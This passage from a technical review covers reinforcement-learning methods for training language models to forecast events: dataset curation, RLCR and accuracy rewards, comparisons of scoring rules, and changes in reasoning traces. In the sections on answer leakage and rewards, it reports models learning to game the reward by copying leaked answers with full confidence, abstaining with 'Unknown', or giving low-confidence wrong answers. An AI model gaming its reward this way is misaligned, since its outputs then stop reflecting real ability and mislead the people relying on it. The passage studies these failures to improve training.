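| Filter for answer type, which removes numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Filter for events from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

About 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places. When the researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the source articles, it answered 95% of the questions correctly, so the articles support the answers to nearly all of them.

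Every question written from a finished article presupposes that something happened, and filtering cannot remove this side effect. From a question about whom Chelsea will face in the round of 16 of the Club World Cup, the forecaster can infer that Chelsea got there. The model therefore gets practice at naming who or where, but little at judging whether an event will happen at all, which is where base rates help most.

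### How leaked answers teach shortcuts

More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer in their text, even though the instructions forbade it. The answer could appear in the background paragraph or in a note on the expected format, such as "full name, for example" followed by the right name. Llama-4-Maverick's rewriting fixed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer string removed the rest.

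Chandak and colleagues tested this cleaning by using the RLCR reward to train Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions without leaks made it better. Training on the fully filtered version gave higher accuracy and better scores with only 10,000 questions. These all came from Forbes, however, so the choice of outlet may have helped too. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, presents this curation as one of its main contributions.

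The researchers attribute the damage to shortcut learning, which the reward could encourage. If the answer is in the text, copying it with a confidence of 1 earns the maximum reward, while weighing the news earns less on average. GRPO reinforces whatever earned more, so the model learns to look for a name in the question and state it confidently. One of the clean questions gives "Jane Doe" as its sample name, and a model trained on leaks might well answer with that name.

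Searching for the exact answer does not catch indirect hints. A validation question asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitors, and its background mentioned that the US Secretary of State issues such directives. The untrained model named Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with a confidence of 0.95. Late in training, the model cited the background and correctly named Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, with a confidence of 0.7. It found the answer by reading the question more closely rather than by judging events better.

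News articles can leak answers too. The researchers used a frozen archive because live web pages change after publication and search rankings reflect what later became important. They gave the model up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. The resolution date can be wrong if a newspaper reports an event late. For the test questions, they had a search-equipped model look for the earliest date the answer was known, but considered this too expensive for the training data.

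### Three rewards

Chandak and colleagues call their main measure a Brier score, but its formula is the same as that of the RLCR reward. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it is higher for better forecasts and includes a point for a correct answer, so "RLCR score" is a clearer name.

They trained Qwen3-8B on the full dataset with three rewards, using GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation. In the table, q is the stated confidence.

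| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² |
| RLCR plus accuracy | 2 − (1 − q)² | −q² |

The paper compares the three rewards on a validation set of 207 questions from Guardian articles of July 2025. Training for accuracy alone gave a negative average RLCR score, lower than the 0 the model would have received by always stating zero confidence. Training with RLCR alone improved both accuracy and the RLCR score, but it raised accuracy less than the accuracy reward did, and it produced the "Unknown" answers. Combining RLCR with accuracy gave the highest accuracy. The paper says in one sentence that the combination had the same RLCR score as RLCR alone and in another that it had a better one, so any difference was probably small.

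### Why the model stopped guessing

RLCR should not reward answering "Unknown" over guessing. Damani and colleagues showed that a guess with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model reports p as its confidence. "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, so such a guess is better on average whenever it has some chance of being right.

For difficult questions, though, it is hardly better at all. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 0.1, its average reward is

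- 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 under RLCR
- 0.1 × 1.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.11 under RLCR plus accuracy

When the model has a 10% chance of being right, the extra point makes the expected reward for guessing eleven times as large. At a 50% chance, it only triples the reward, from 0.25 to 0.75, so it matters most on the questions where the model is most likely to answer "Unknown".

The 0.01 also depends on the model already stating the right confidence. The next table gives the average reward for the same 10% guess at different stated confidences.

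| Stated confidence | RLCR | RLCR plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.85 | −0.55 | −0.45 |

Under RLCR, the guess scores worse than "Unknown" once the stated confidence is more than double the true chance. With the extra point, the guess scores better up to a confidence of about 0.43. The untrained model was often far too confident, as in the Harvard example, and in those cases switching to "Unknown" would raise its RLCR score. Keeping the guess and lowering the confidence to 0.1 would score only 0.01 higher than "Unknown".

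Once the model's confidence is low, training also does little to improve its guesses. Under RLCR, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one given with the same confidence q. At a confidence of 0.02 the difference is 0.04, and at zero there is no difference, so training does not favor good guesses over bad ones. Chandak and colleagues give essentially this explanation. The accuracy point raises the difference to 1 + 2q.

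GRPO adds a further obstacle. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, and if all eight are "Unknown", the model learns nothing from them. If seven are "Unknown" and one is a guess with a well-calibrated confidence of 10%, the guess will be wrong nine times out of ten, and each time it is wrong, training makes the model slightly less likely to give that guess. The occasional correct guess more than makes up for this on average, but a model that sees each question only a few times may never make one.

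This failure comes from poor exploration. Guessing honestly earns the most under this proper reward, but the reward does not ensure that training finds that behaviour. In the log version of RLCR, the reward itself is flawed. A deliberate mistake earns more than many honest attempts, so better exploration would only make the model discover this sooner. Tan and colleagues found that other language models trained with the log score also abstained on almost every question, with accuracy near zero.

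The exploration account is still a hypothesis, because Chandak and colleagues did not report how often the model tried real guesses during training, or whether sampling more answers per question would have helped. Tan and colleagues' small model kept nearly all of its accuracy under RLCR on hard trivia questions, where it was right only about 20% of the time, so difficulty alone does not seem to be enough to make a model answer "Unknown". But accuracy is a weak test of this, because replacing a guess that has a 2% chance of being right with "Unknown" barely lowers it.

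Leaving out the standard-deviation normalisation probably helped. With it, the only guess in a group with seven "Unknown" answers would get an advantage of about +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, regardless of the reward's size. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then have a strongly negative advantage on average, and the extra accuracy point would make no difference in such a group.

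Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns of a "calibrated but wrong" shortcut, in which models learn to give incorrect answers with low confidence, and adds a separate reward for correctness to prevent this. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and checked how often a model was right on its other attempts at questions to which it sometimes answered "I don't know". On many of these questions the model was usually wrong, but on some it was right more than half the time, and on a few nearly always, so some of its refusals were probably unnecessary.

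### Does the extra point harm calibration?

In theory, the second reward for correctness does not change the best answer or the best confidence to state. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is p + 2pq − q², where q is the stated confidence. The new term, p, does not depend on q, so the best confidence is still q = p. At that confidence the reward is p + p², which rises with p, so the most likely answer is still the best one to give. Rewarding correctness twice therefore changes only how strongly training pushes the model to find good answers.

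RLCR's single point for correctness is exactly the minimum needed to stop deliberate mistakes from paying. The second point leaves a wide margin.

In practice, the extra point could add noise, because answers in the same group now differ by a whole point depending on whether they are right. This could outweigh small differences in how accurate their stated confidence is. The validation results do not suggest much harm. Suppose the model replaced "Unknown" on 36% of the questions (the drop from 40% to 4%) with guesses that had a 10% chance of being right, and stated 10% confidence in each. Its accuracy would rise by 3.6 percentage points, but its RLCR score would rise by only 0.0036, which is too small a change to detect with 207 questions. The RLCR score stayed about the same, which is consistent with the new guesses being well calibrated but also with slight overconfidence.

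A lower ECE for the RLCR-only model would not have settled the question either. An answer of "Unknown" with zero confidence is always wrong, so it counts as perfectly calibrated. If a model answers 40% of questions this way and its confidence is off by 15 percentage points on the rest, its overall ECE is only 9 points.

### Guesses in place of "Unknown"

One test question was what name the new pope would take on 8 May 2025. OpenForecaster8B wrote that the articles did not give the name, reasoned that popes tend to choose traditional names, and guessed "Pius" with a confidence of 0.1. The answer was Leo XIV. Chandak and colleagues list this among the model's systematic failures because it relied on general knowledge when it should have acknowledged that the articles did not contain the answer. But the accuracy point is meant to encourage guesses like this one. If such guesses are right one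 time in ten, a confidence of 0.1 is correct. A user who dislikes them can treat answers below some confidence threshold as "I don't know", but can't recover a guess from "Unknown".

A more serious failure on the list is that the model often picks the most prominent candidate when the articles mention several. For example, it predicted with a confidence of 0.4 that Chelsea would face Bayern Munich, citing Bayern's strength, but Chelsea's opponent was Benfica. Picking the strongest team is a reasonable use of base rates, so one wrong forecast proves little. But a habit of choosing the most famous name would be closer to relying on a single big idea than to weighing the evidence.

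In the published traces, confidence fell as training went on. Asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, the untrained model answered South Korea with a confidence of 0.85. Midway through training it gave South Korea 0.6, and later it gave China 0.3 and mentioned India, the expected answer, as another possibility. The later response covers more candidates and includes the caveat that no article confirms a specific announcement, so the lower confidence looks warranted. However, these traces are weak evidence about reasoning style, because the researchers chose the three examples and the texts are summaries that the model wrote after its longer reasoning.

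The prompt also encouraged this kind of talk by explaining the scoring formula and telling the model to reason about uncertainty and maximise its score. In one trace from the middle of training, the model writes that a higher probability is better if its answer is right and a lower one is better if it is wrong, then settles on 0.6. A model trained with the same reward but a plainer prompt might write quite differently.

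### Results on later events

The final training run combined the 52,183 news questions with about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which were scored with the ordinary Brier reward. Judging by the paper's breakdown by question type, accuracy on the Guardian validation set rose from about 36% to 43%. Accuracy improved most on questions beginning with "what", from 15% to 29%, and did not improve on sports questions. Because the validation set had guided their design choices, the researchers held back a separate test set until the end.

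The test set had 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, from five outlets not used for training. OpenForecaster8B got 33% right. It had a better RLCR score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about fifteen times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than the other large models. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that started out much weaker, by 25 percentage points.

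A smaller experiment, with 20,000 open-ended questions, gives an idea of where the gains come from. The average RLCR score can be written as

accuracy² − reliability + resolution

where the last two terms are those of the Brier decomposition, applied to the model's confidence in its answers. Accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, which adds only 0.013 to the score. The score itself rose by 0.095, from −0.009 to 0.086. Most of the gain therefore came from better confidence, meaning better calibration, a better separation of right answers from wrong ones, or both.

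In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 reasoning traces from Grok-3-Mini and then applied their usual reinforcement learning. The resulting model was more accurate than OpenForecaster8B and much better calibrated, but its RLCR score was slightly lower. The same formula implies that its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On FutureX, an outside benchmark, OpenForecaster8B had the highest accuracy by a wide margin and came close to the best RLCR score. The test used only 86 questions, all yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. The comparison was also limited to models released before April 2025, so that none would know more about recent events, according to *OpenForecaster*, an online post about the project. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B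 did significantly better than OpenForecaster8B. The researchers also report that training made OpenForecaster8B's forecasts of related events more consistent.

Ye and colleagues later applied the recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, the much larger model they used in their own experiments, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The Brier score here is the ordinary one, summed over all options, so lower is better.

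| Test | Accuracy, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | 41.6% to 42.8% | 0.731 to 0.765 |
| FutureX (343 events) | 51.3% to 52.6% | 0.612 to 0.583 |

The confidence intervals overlap in every case, so the recipe had no clear effect on either test. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the model was trained on a fixed set of articles, since the trained model searched for less news on its own. The format may also have mattered, because the recipe mostly trains a model to give one answer and rate its confidence in it, while the tests require probabilities across a list of options.

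### Calibration on other subjects

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster8B, without any news articles, on three sets of questions unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a range of academic subjects). It was better calibrated than the untrained model on all three. They suggest using this improved calibration to reduce false statements, for instance by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 0.1.

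This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than how uncertain the news is, but it is less clear what it learned. If the untrained model was overconfident on all three sets, lowering every confidence would have improved calibration on all of them, even if the model was no better at recognising which of its answers were doubtful. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that training also raised the confidence of right answers relative to wrong ones. Calibration error can also remain large after a large improvement, as it did for Wu and colleagues' mathematics model on SimpleQA.

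Transfer was weaker between open-ended and yes-or-no questions. Training only on open-ended news questions did not improve Qwen3-8B's forecasts on yes-or-no Metaculus questions, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved its RLCR score on open-ended ones. The researchers therefore trained on both, and found that the yes-or-no forecasts improved only when the two kinds were in separate batches.

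## Five scoring rules compared on one model

Most of the experiments so far used a single proper score as the reward, usually Brier or log, and differed in too many other ways to show how much the choice of rule matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, published in August 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same questions, changing only the scoring rule. The five models had similar accuracy but differed in calibration, reasoning length and how extreme their forecasts were.

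### The shared set-up

The researchers used 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and held back 965 for testing. All came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and outcome. They followed the procedure that Turtel and colleagues introduced in *Future-as-Label*. Software writes each question from articles available on the forecast date, and a separate language model finds the outcome in later articles.

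All five models got the same prompt, which included summaries of the dated articles. Its instructions were to give a well-calibrated forecast and to widen the uncertainty when the articles contained little information. These instructions may have made every model more cautious, but they cannot explain the differences between the models.

Each model trained for 200 steps of 32 questions, with eight answers per question. The total of 6,400 questions was less than one pass through the training set. The researchers used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out standard-deviation normalisation. They also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because it would have added a second goal to the scoring rule. They clipped forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log reward could not fall below about −6.9.

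### Which errors each rule penalizes

The spherical score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of the event. A forecast of 0.7 earns 0.92 if the event happens and 0.39 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

The beta scores come from Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. They start from people who must decide whether to act on a forecast. Each person acts if the forecast is above some threshold t. Acting when nothing happens costs t, and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − t. A person with a threshold of 0.2 therefore considers a missed event four times as bad as a false alarm. Nearly every proper score is a sum of these costs over all thresholds, and the rules differ only in how much weight w(t) they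 give to each threshold. The reward is

- −∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, over thresholds from p to 1, if the event happens
- −∫ t w(t) dt, over thresholds from 0 to p, if it does not

For Beta(2,8), w(t) is 72t(1 − t)⁷, which puts 93% of the weight below 0.4. For Beta(8,8), w(t) is 51,480t⁷(1 − t)⁷, which puts 90% of it between 0.3 and 0.7. Beta(8,8) is partway to the limit in which both parameters grow equally without bound and the score depends only on whether the forecast was on the correct side of 0.5.

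The weight also determines the penalty for a small error. If the true chance is p and the forecast misses it by a small amount d, the expected loss rises by about ½ × w(p) × d², as Buja and colleagues show. The table gives the weights for the rewards used in the study. The spherical weight is 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2). *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives this formula and suggests the spherical score for finely balanced cases such as slightly biased coins.

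| Rule | Weight at 0.02 | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 51 | 11 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Brier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spherical | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Beta(2,8) | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.00001 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0000001 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.002 |

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 and the model reports 0.01. The expected loss, relative to reporting 0.1, is 0.14 under the log score, 0.008 under the Brier score and Beta(2,8), 0.005 under the spherical score, and less than a millionth under Beta(8,8). Reporting 0.1 still minimizes expected loss under Beta(8,8), but a model trained with that rule would need an enormous number of questions to learn this.

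### Why the same ideal answer can produce different models

All five rules are strictly proper, so a model with unlimited data and perfect training would learn the same forecasts from each. But in 200 steps, a model learns mostly from the errors that change its reward the most. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so learning depends on the gap between their rewards. The next table shows that gap for two pairs of sampled forecasts.

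| Rule | 0.05 against 0.15, event happens | 0.05 against 0.15, no event | 0.45 against 0.55, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Brier | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Spherical | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.15 |

Under the log score, the largest updates come from events that happened despite a low forecast. Under Beta(8,8), questions with low forecasts barely change the model. Low forecasts should have been common, since only 27% of the training questions resolved yes. An optimiser can compensate for rewards that are all small, but not for a rule that gives most questions hundreds of times less influence than a few others.

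The rules also differ in how they penalize forecasts that are too high versus too low. For an event with a true chance of 0.2, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same expected Brier loss. Under the log score, forecasting 0.1 instead of 0.2 adds about 1.7 times as much expected loss as forecasting 0.3. Under Beta(8,8), 0.3 adds nearly 28 times as much as 0.1. A model that cannot forecast the exact chance does better to err in the direction with the smaller penalty, which for unlikely events means too high under the log score and too low under Beta(8,8). Tan and colleagues saw this kind of bias in their models' confidence in short answers.

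### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

The researchers sampled five forecasts per test question and scored all of them. AUROC again measures how well the forecasts rank events.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
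| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

A constant forecast at the 28.5% base rate would score 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and the model trained with the Brier reward beat it by 0.039. Training more than doubled the model's advantage over a constant forecast, but the advantage is still modest.

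All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one, but the differences among them are much less certain. The Brier and log models differed by 0.0005, while the 95% confidence interval for the Brier model's improvement over the untrained model runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The ranking also depends on how the forecasts are counted. With only one forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score (0.1653), narrowly ahead of the spherical and Brier models.

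The Beta(8,8) model was unusually poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was clearly better than the untrained model's, but its log score was hardly better. Confident but wrong forecasts would produce this pattern, because the log score penalizes them far more heavily than the Brier score does, and the Beta(8,8) rule does little to discourage extreme forecasts.

Only the log and Brier models did best on the score they were trained on. The Brier model had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained with the Beta(8,8) reward came last of the five on that score (−0.111, against −0.108 for the Brier model). The reward probably gave it too little to learn from; it had not given up accuracy elsewhere to do well near 0.5.

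The results compare the five rules under one training setup, so they don't show the best each rule can do. The researchers used the same learning rate for all five, and Beta(8,8) might have done better with another rate or a longer run.

### Splitting the improvement into bias, information and noise

To find out why the forecasts improved, the researchers used a method that two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had helped develop for human forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an example in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads.

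Without further information, the right probability to forecast for two heads in two tosses of a fair coin is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the first toss will say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so their variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36, which is biased because it is too high on average. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster mistakes the result of some other coin toss for the first toss and switches between 0.5 and 0.

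For real events, nobody sees these components directly, so the method estimates them with a statistical model.

1. It gives each event a position on a hidden scale, and the event happens if the position is above zero.
2. It treats each forecast as a reading of that position. Bias is the average gap between the readings and the true positions. Information is the covariance between the two, meaning how far they move together. Noise is the rest of the variation in the readings.
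3. It estimates all three for the untrained and the trained model from their forecasts and the outcomes.
4. It replaces the untrained model's bias, information and noise with the trained model's, one at a time, and calculates how much each replacement changes the expected Brier score.

The order of the replacements affects the result. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, one group of forecasters knows nothing and answers 0 or 1 at random, for a Brier score of 0.5, while another group is always right. If the first group gets perfect information before the noise is removed, its answers stay random and its score does not improve, so the method attributes the whole 0.5 to removing the noise. If the noise is removed first, the group always answers 0.5 and scores 0.25, so the method attributes 0.25 to noise and 0.25 to information. Averaging over all possible orders, as the method does, gives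 0.375 for noise and 0.125 for information.

The table shows the estimated contributions for the five models, as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the component made the score worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
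| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Lower bias contributed the most for four of the models and tied with information for Beta(8,8). The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model had overestimated how often things happen. One possible reason is that news covers deals that might happen, but most questions about such deals resolve no. For example, one of the study's sample questions asks whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by the end of February 2026, and several of the article summaries describe progress in the talks, including a report that only "minor details" remained.

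A model can fix this error by using the success rate of similar deals, as a fox-like forecaster would, or simply by lowering its forecasts. The study did not test the untrained model with all its forecasts reduced by a fixed amount, which would have shown how much of the gain required a change in reasoning.

The same method gives different results for people. Good Judgment Project superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, beat untrained individuals mainly because their forecasts were less noisy. Lower noise reduced the untrained group's Brier score by 23.5%, lower bias by 15% and better information by 8%. A course in probability also improved people's forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

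### Did any of the models know more?

The Brier model appears to have improved partly by extracting more information from the articles, and the log model by making its forecasts less noisy. The estimates for these two models were fairly stable. The Brier model had the largest information contribution and the log model had a positive noise contribution whether the researchers used one forecast per question, all five, or the median of the five. The sign of the spherical model's noise contribution depended on which of these they used.

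But "information" in this method does not quite mean knowledge. Satopää and colleagues point out that the method counts overconfidence as noise, because overconfident forecasts vary more than the outcomes justify. Under their formulas, making every forecast more extreme increases both the estimated noise and the estimated information.

Suppose a hypothetical model has an information value of 0.30 and a noise value of 0.10. Stretching its forecasts by 30% on the hidden scale moves 0.2 to about 0.14 and 0.8 to about 0.86. This raises the information value to 0.37 and the noise value to 0.24, even though the model has learned nothing and ranks the events exactly as before.

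AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can help distinguish the two cases. The Beta(8,8) model had nearly three times the log model's information contribution but a slightly lower AUROC and much more noise, which looks like stretching. The Brier model had the highest AUROC and the largest information contribution, which is better evidence that it had learned to separate likely events from unlikely ones. However, the evidence came from one training run.

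The log model's noise contribution is consistent with its reward. The log score punishes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong, and making fewer of those would count as less noise. The log model's answers also seem to have varied less between attempts than the untrained model's, since taking the median of five forecasts improved its Brier score by 0.003, compared with 0.007 for the untrained model. The untrained model's improvement was about a third of the gain from training with the Brier reward.

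Turtel and colleagues suggest that a low-noise model may be preferable when someone acts on a single forecast, while a noisier model with low bias may be attractive when repeated forecasts can be averaged. They add that better information may be especially valuable for ranking or prioritizing. They also propose combining models trained with different rewards but did not test this.

### Repeat runs

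Training involves chance because the sampled answers differ between runs. The researchers therefore repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices).

| Measure | Log reward, range (mean) | Brier reward, range (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.164–0.167 (0.1651) | 0.164–0.168 (0.1662) |
| ECE | 0.031–0.063 (0.043) | 0.059–0.073 (0.066) |
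| AUROC | 0.735–0.743 (0.7395) | 0.733–0.752 (0.7395) |

The Brier model no longer led in ranking. One of its three runs reached an AUROC of 0.752, but the other two scored below every log run. The log reward now had a slightly better average Brier score and was still better calibrated on average, though its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

The split into bias, information and noise did hold up. Compared with the log models, the Brier models gained 2.5% of the Brier score from information, but lost 2.3% to noise and 1.2% to bias. The researchers consider this difference robust, with a probability above 99.9% for each component. However, stretching forecasts toward 0 and 1 would also produce more information, more noise and an identical AUROC. The repeat runs therefore support a lasting difference in how extreme the models' forecasts are, but they do not show that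 the Brier reward taught the model to better distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

The spherical and beta models had only one run each. The three Brier runs differ by 0.005 in Brier score, more than the 0.003 gap between the best and fourth-best models in the main comparison, so the order of those four could easily be luck. Beta(8,8)'s poor result is less likely to be luck, because its Brier score and ECE were worse than those of all six repeat runs.

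Other evidence does not settle the choice between log and Brier either. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air without normalisation, the Brier reward did slightly better than the log reward on both scores. The best reward may depend on the task, or the difference may again be due to chance.

Lightning Rod Labs' *The Future is the Label* presents the study alongside the company's own forecasting models. Three of the five authors work at the company, but it has no obvious stake in which scoring rule performs best.

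### Reasoning length

The models differed most visibly in how much they wrote. The spherical model averaged 363 tokens per answer, compared with 663 for the untrained model and 2,692 for the Beta(8,8) model. None of the rewards included a term for length, but if longer answers happened to score better early in a run, GRPO would have pushed the model towards writing more.

Models that wrote longer answers did not forecast better. The Beta(8,8) model wrote the most and had the worst Brier score of the five. The log model wrote less than half as much as the Brier model and forecast about as well. In Karvetski and colleagues' study of human rationales, length was also almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts.

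The length of a trace is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was fox-like. In 2,700 tokens, the model might compare several scenarios and revise its estimate, or repeat the same doubts. A trace of 360 tokens has room for a base rate and an argument on each side. The study includes sample questions and articles but no reasoning traces, and the researchers did not grade the traces for reasoning patterns.

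The paper also gives no answer lengths for the repeat runs, so it is unclear whether the Brier reward tends to produce longer answers than the log reward or did so only in one run. The difference in length also complicates the main comparison. The models had the same number of steps and sampled answers, but the model with the longest answers generated about seven times as much text as the one with the shortest, so the reward was not quite the only thing that varied.

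## What training does to the written reasoning: supply-chain shocks and American football

The comparison of five scoring rules measured how much the models wrote, but not what kind of reasoning they wrote. Two other studies from 2026 examined the reasoning. One found that training on supply-chain outcomes made a model reason more like a statistician, while the other found that training on the results of American football games made a model's reasoning incoherent.

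### Forecasting supply-chain shocks

In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, the open model also used in the scoring-rule comparison. Each question was about one of 25 countries or 88 product types and its monthly index of supply disruption, which economists calculate from trade data. The model had to give the probability of a shock in the next month, defined as a rise in the index of more than one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. In October 2025, for example, the furniture index stood at 0.53, and a shock meant a rise of more than 0.35 by November. The prompt gave the index's current value, its latest change and recent news.

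Training used a form of GRPO, with the log score of the forecast as the reward. The 4,972 training questions ran from January 2022 to September 2025, and the 452 test questions covered the following four months. Shocks occurred in 14.9% of the training cases and 10.4% of the test cases.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Shocks among its top 10% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 35% |
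| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 9% |
| Untrained model | 0.143 | 0.174 | 13% |
| Always 14.9% | 0.095 | – | – |

GPT-5 and the untrained model both did worse than a constant forecast of 14.9%. That forecast would achieve about three quarters of the trained model's improvement in Brier score (0.048 of 0.064), so most of what the model needed to learn was that shocks are rare. The constant forecast would also have a slightly better ECE than the trained model, at 0.045, which is the gap between 14.9% and the 10.4% of cases in which a shock occurred.

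The remaining quarter required telling likely shocks from unlikely ones, and the trained model did this better than the others. Of the 46 questions it rated most likely to be shocks (the top 10%), 16 turned out to be shocks, compared with 6 of the untrained model's top 46 and 4 of GPT-5's. A random 46 would have included about 5. These numbers are small, and shocks to different products in the same month may share a cause, so the test's 452 questions provide less evidence than 452 independent ones would.

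It is also unclear how much the news helped. A simple statistical model that used only the index values might have done as well, but the study did not include one as a baseline. All three authors work for Lightning Rod Labs.

### More statistics in the traces

To see how the reasoning had changed, Turtel and colleagues gave both models' traces on the test questions to another language model. This judge marked each of six behaviours as present or absent.

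| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a base rate or typical frequency | 9% | 50% |
| Treats the problem as a random process | 48% | 100% |
| States a forecasting model, such as a continuing trend | 25% | 96% |
| Links evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
| Revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |

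The only instructions in the prompt were to give a probability and a brief explanation based on the news. It did not mention base rates or revision, so training produced the habits of starting from a base rate and revising the estimate, or at least made them much more common. Both habits are signs of fox-like reasoning, and this is the most direct evidence so far that a proper scoring rule can encourage them.

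The third sign, weighing considerations for and against, is harder to find in the results. The share of traces that linked evidence to outcomes rose by only three percentage points, about as much as chance could produce with 452 traces. The researchers write that the trained model used evidence in the news more consistently, but their counts barely support this. The untrained model already combined several factors in 94% of its traces.

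The researchers acknowledge that the judge looked for the presence of each behaviour, not whether the model carried it out correctly. Some categories also overlap. A remark that a large rise would be "a tail event" could count both as a base rate and as treating the problem as a random process. Longer traces have more chances to include each behaviour, and the researchers describe the untrained model's reasoning as short, but they do not report lengths. They also do not check the judge's marks against a human reader's.

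The questions suit statistical reasoning. If monthly changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, they exceed one standard deviation about 16% of the time, close to the 14.9% rate of shocks in the training data. A model can therefore estimate the base rate from the definition of a shock, without knowledge of supply chains, which it could not do for a question about a ceasefire. When Lightning Rod's researchers trained the same model with the same type of reward on general news questions, its answers became shorter than before training, so the questions probably explain much of the change in style.

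### Checking the arithmetic in one forecast

The study includes one pair of reasoning traces, about trade in residues and waste. The index stood at 0.97 in November 2025, up 0.28 from October, and a rise of more than 0.46 in December would count as a shock.

The untrained model wrote that this would be a large jump, that a shortage of raw materials could increase disruption, that new technologies might reduce it, and that a shock was unlikely. It then answered 0.20.

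The trained model went through more steps:

1. It assumed that the next change would resemble the last one, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.46. A shock is then 0.18 above the average, or 0.39 standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 0.35.
2. It assumed instead that changes average zero. A shock is then exactly one standard deviation above the average, which gives about 0.16.
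3. It settled on a range of 0.25 to 0.30, judged the news to be mixed, and answered 0.30.

Both calculations are correct, but the assumptions behind the 0.35 are not. The model called its method a random walk. In a random walk, the index is equally likely to rise or fall from its current level, so the expected change is zero and the answer is 0.16. The model instead assumed that the latest rise would repeat in full.

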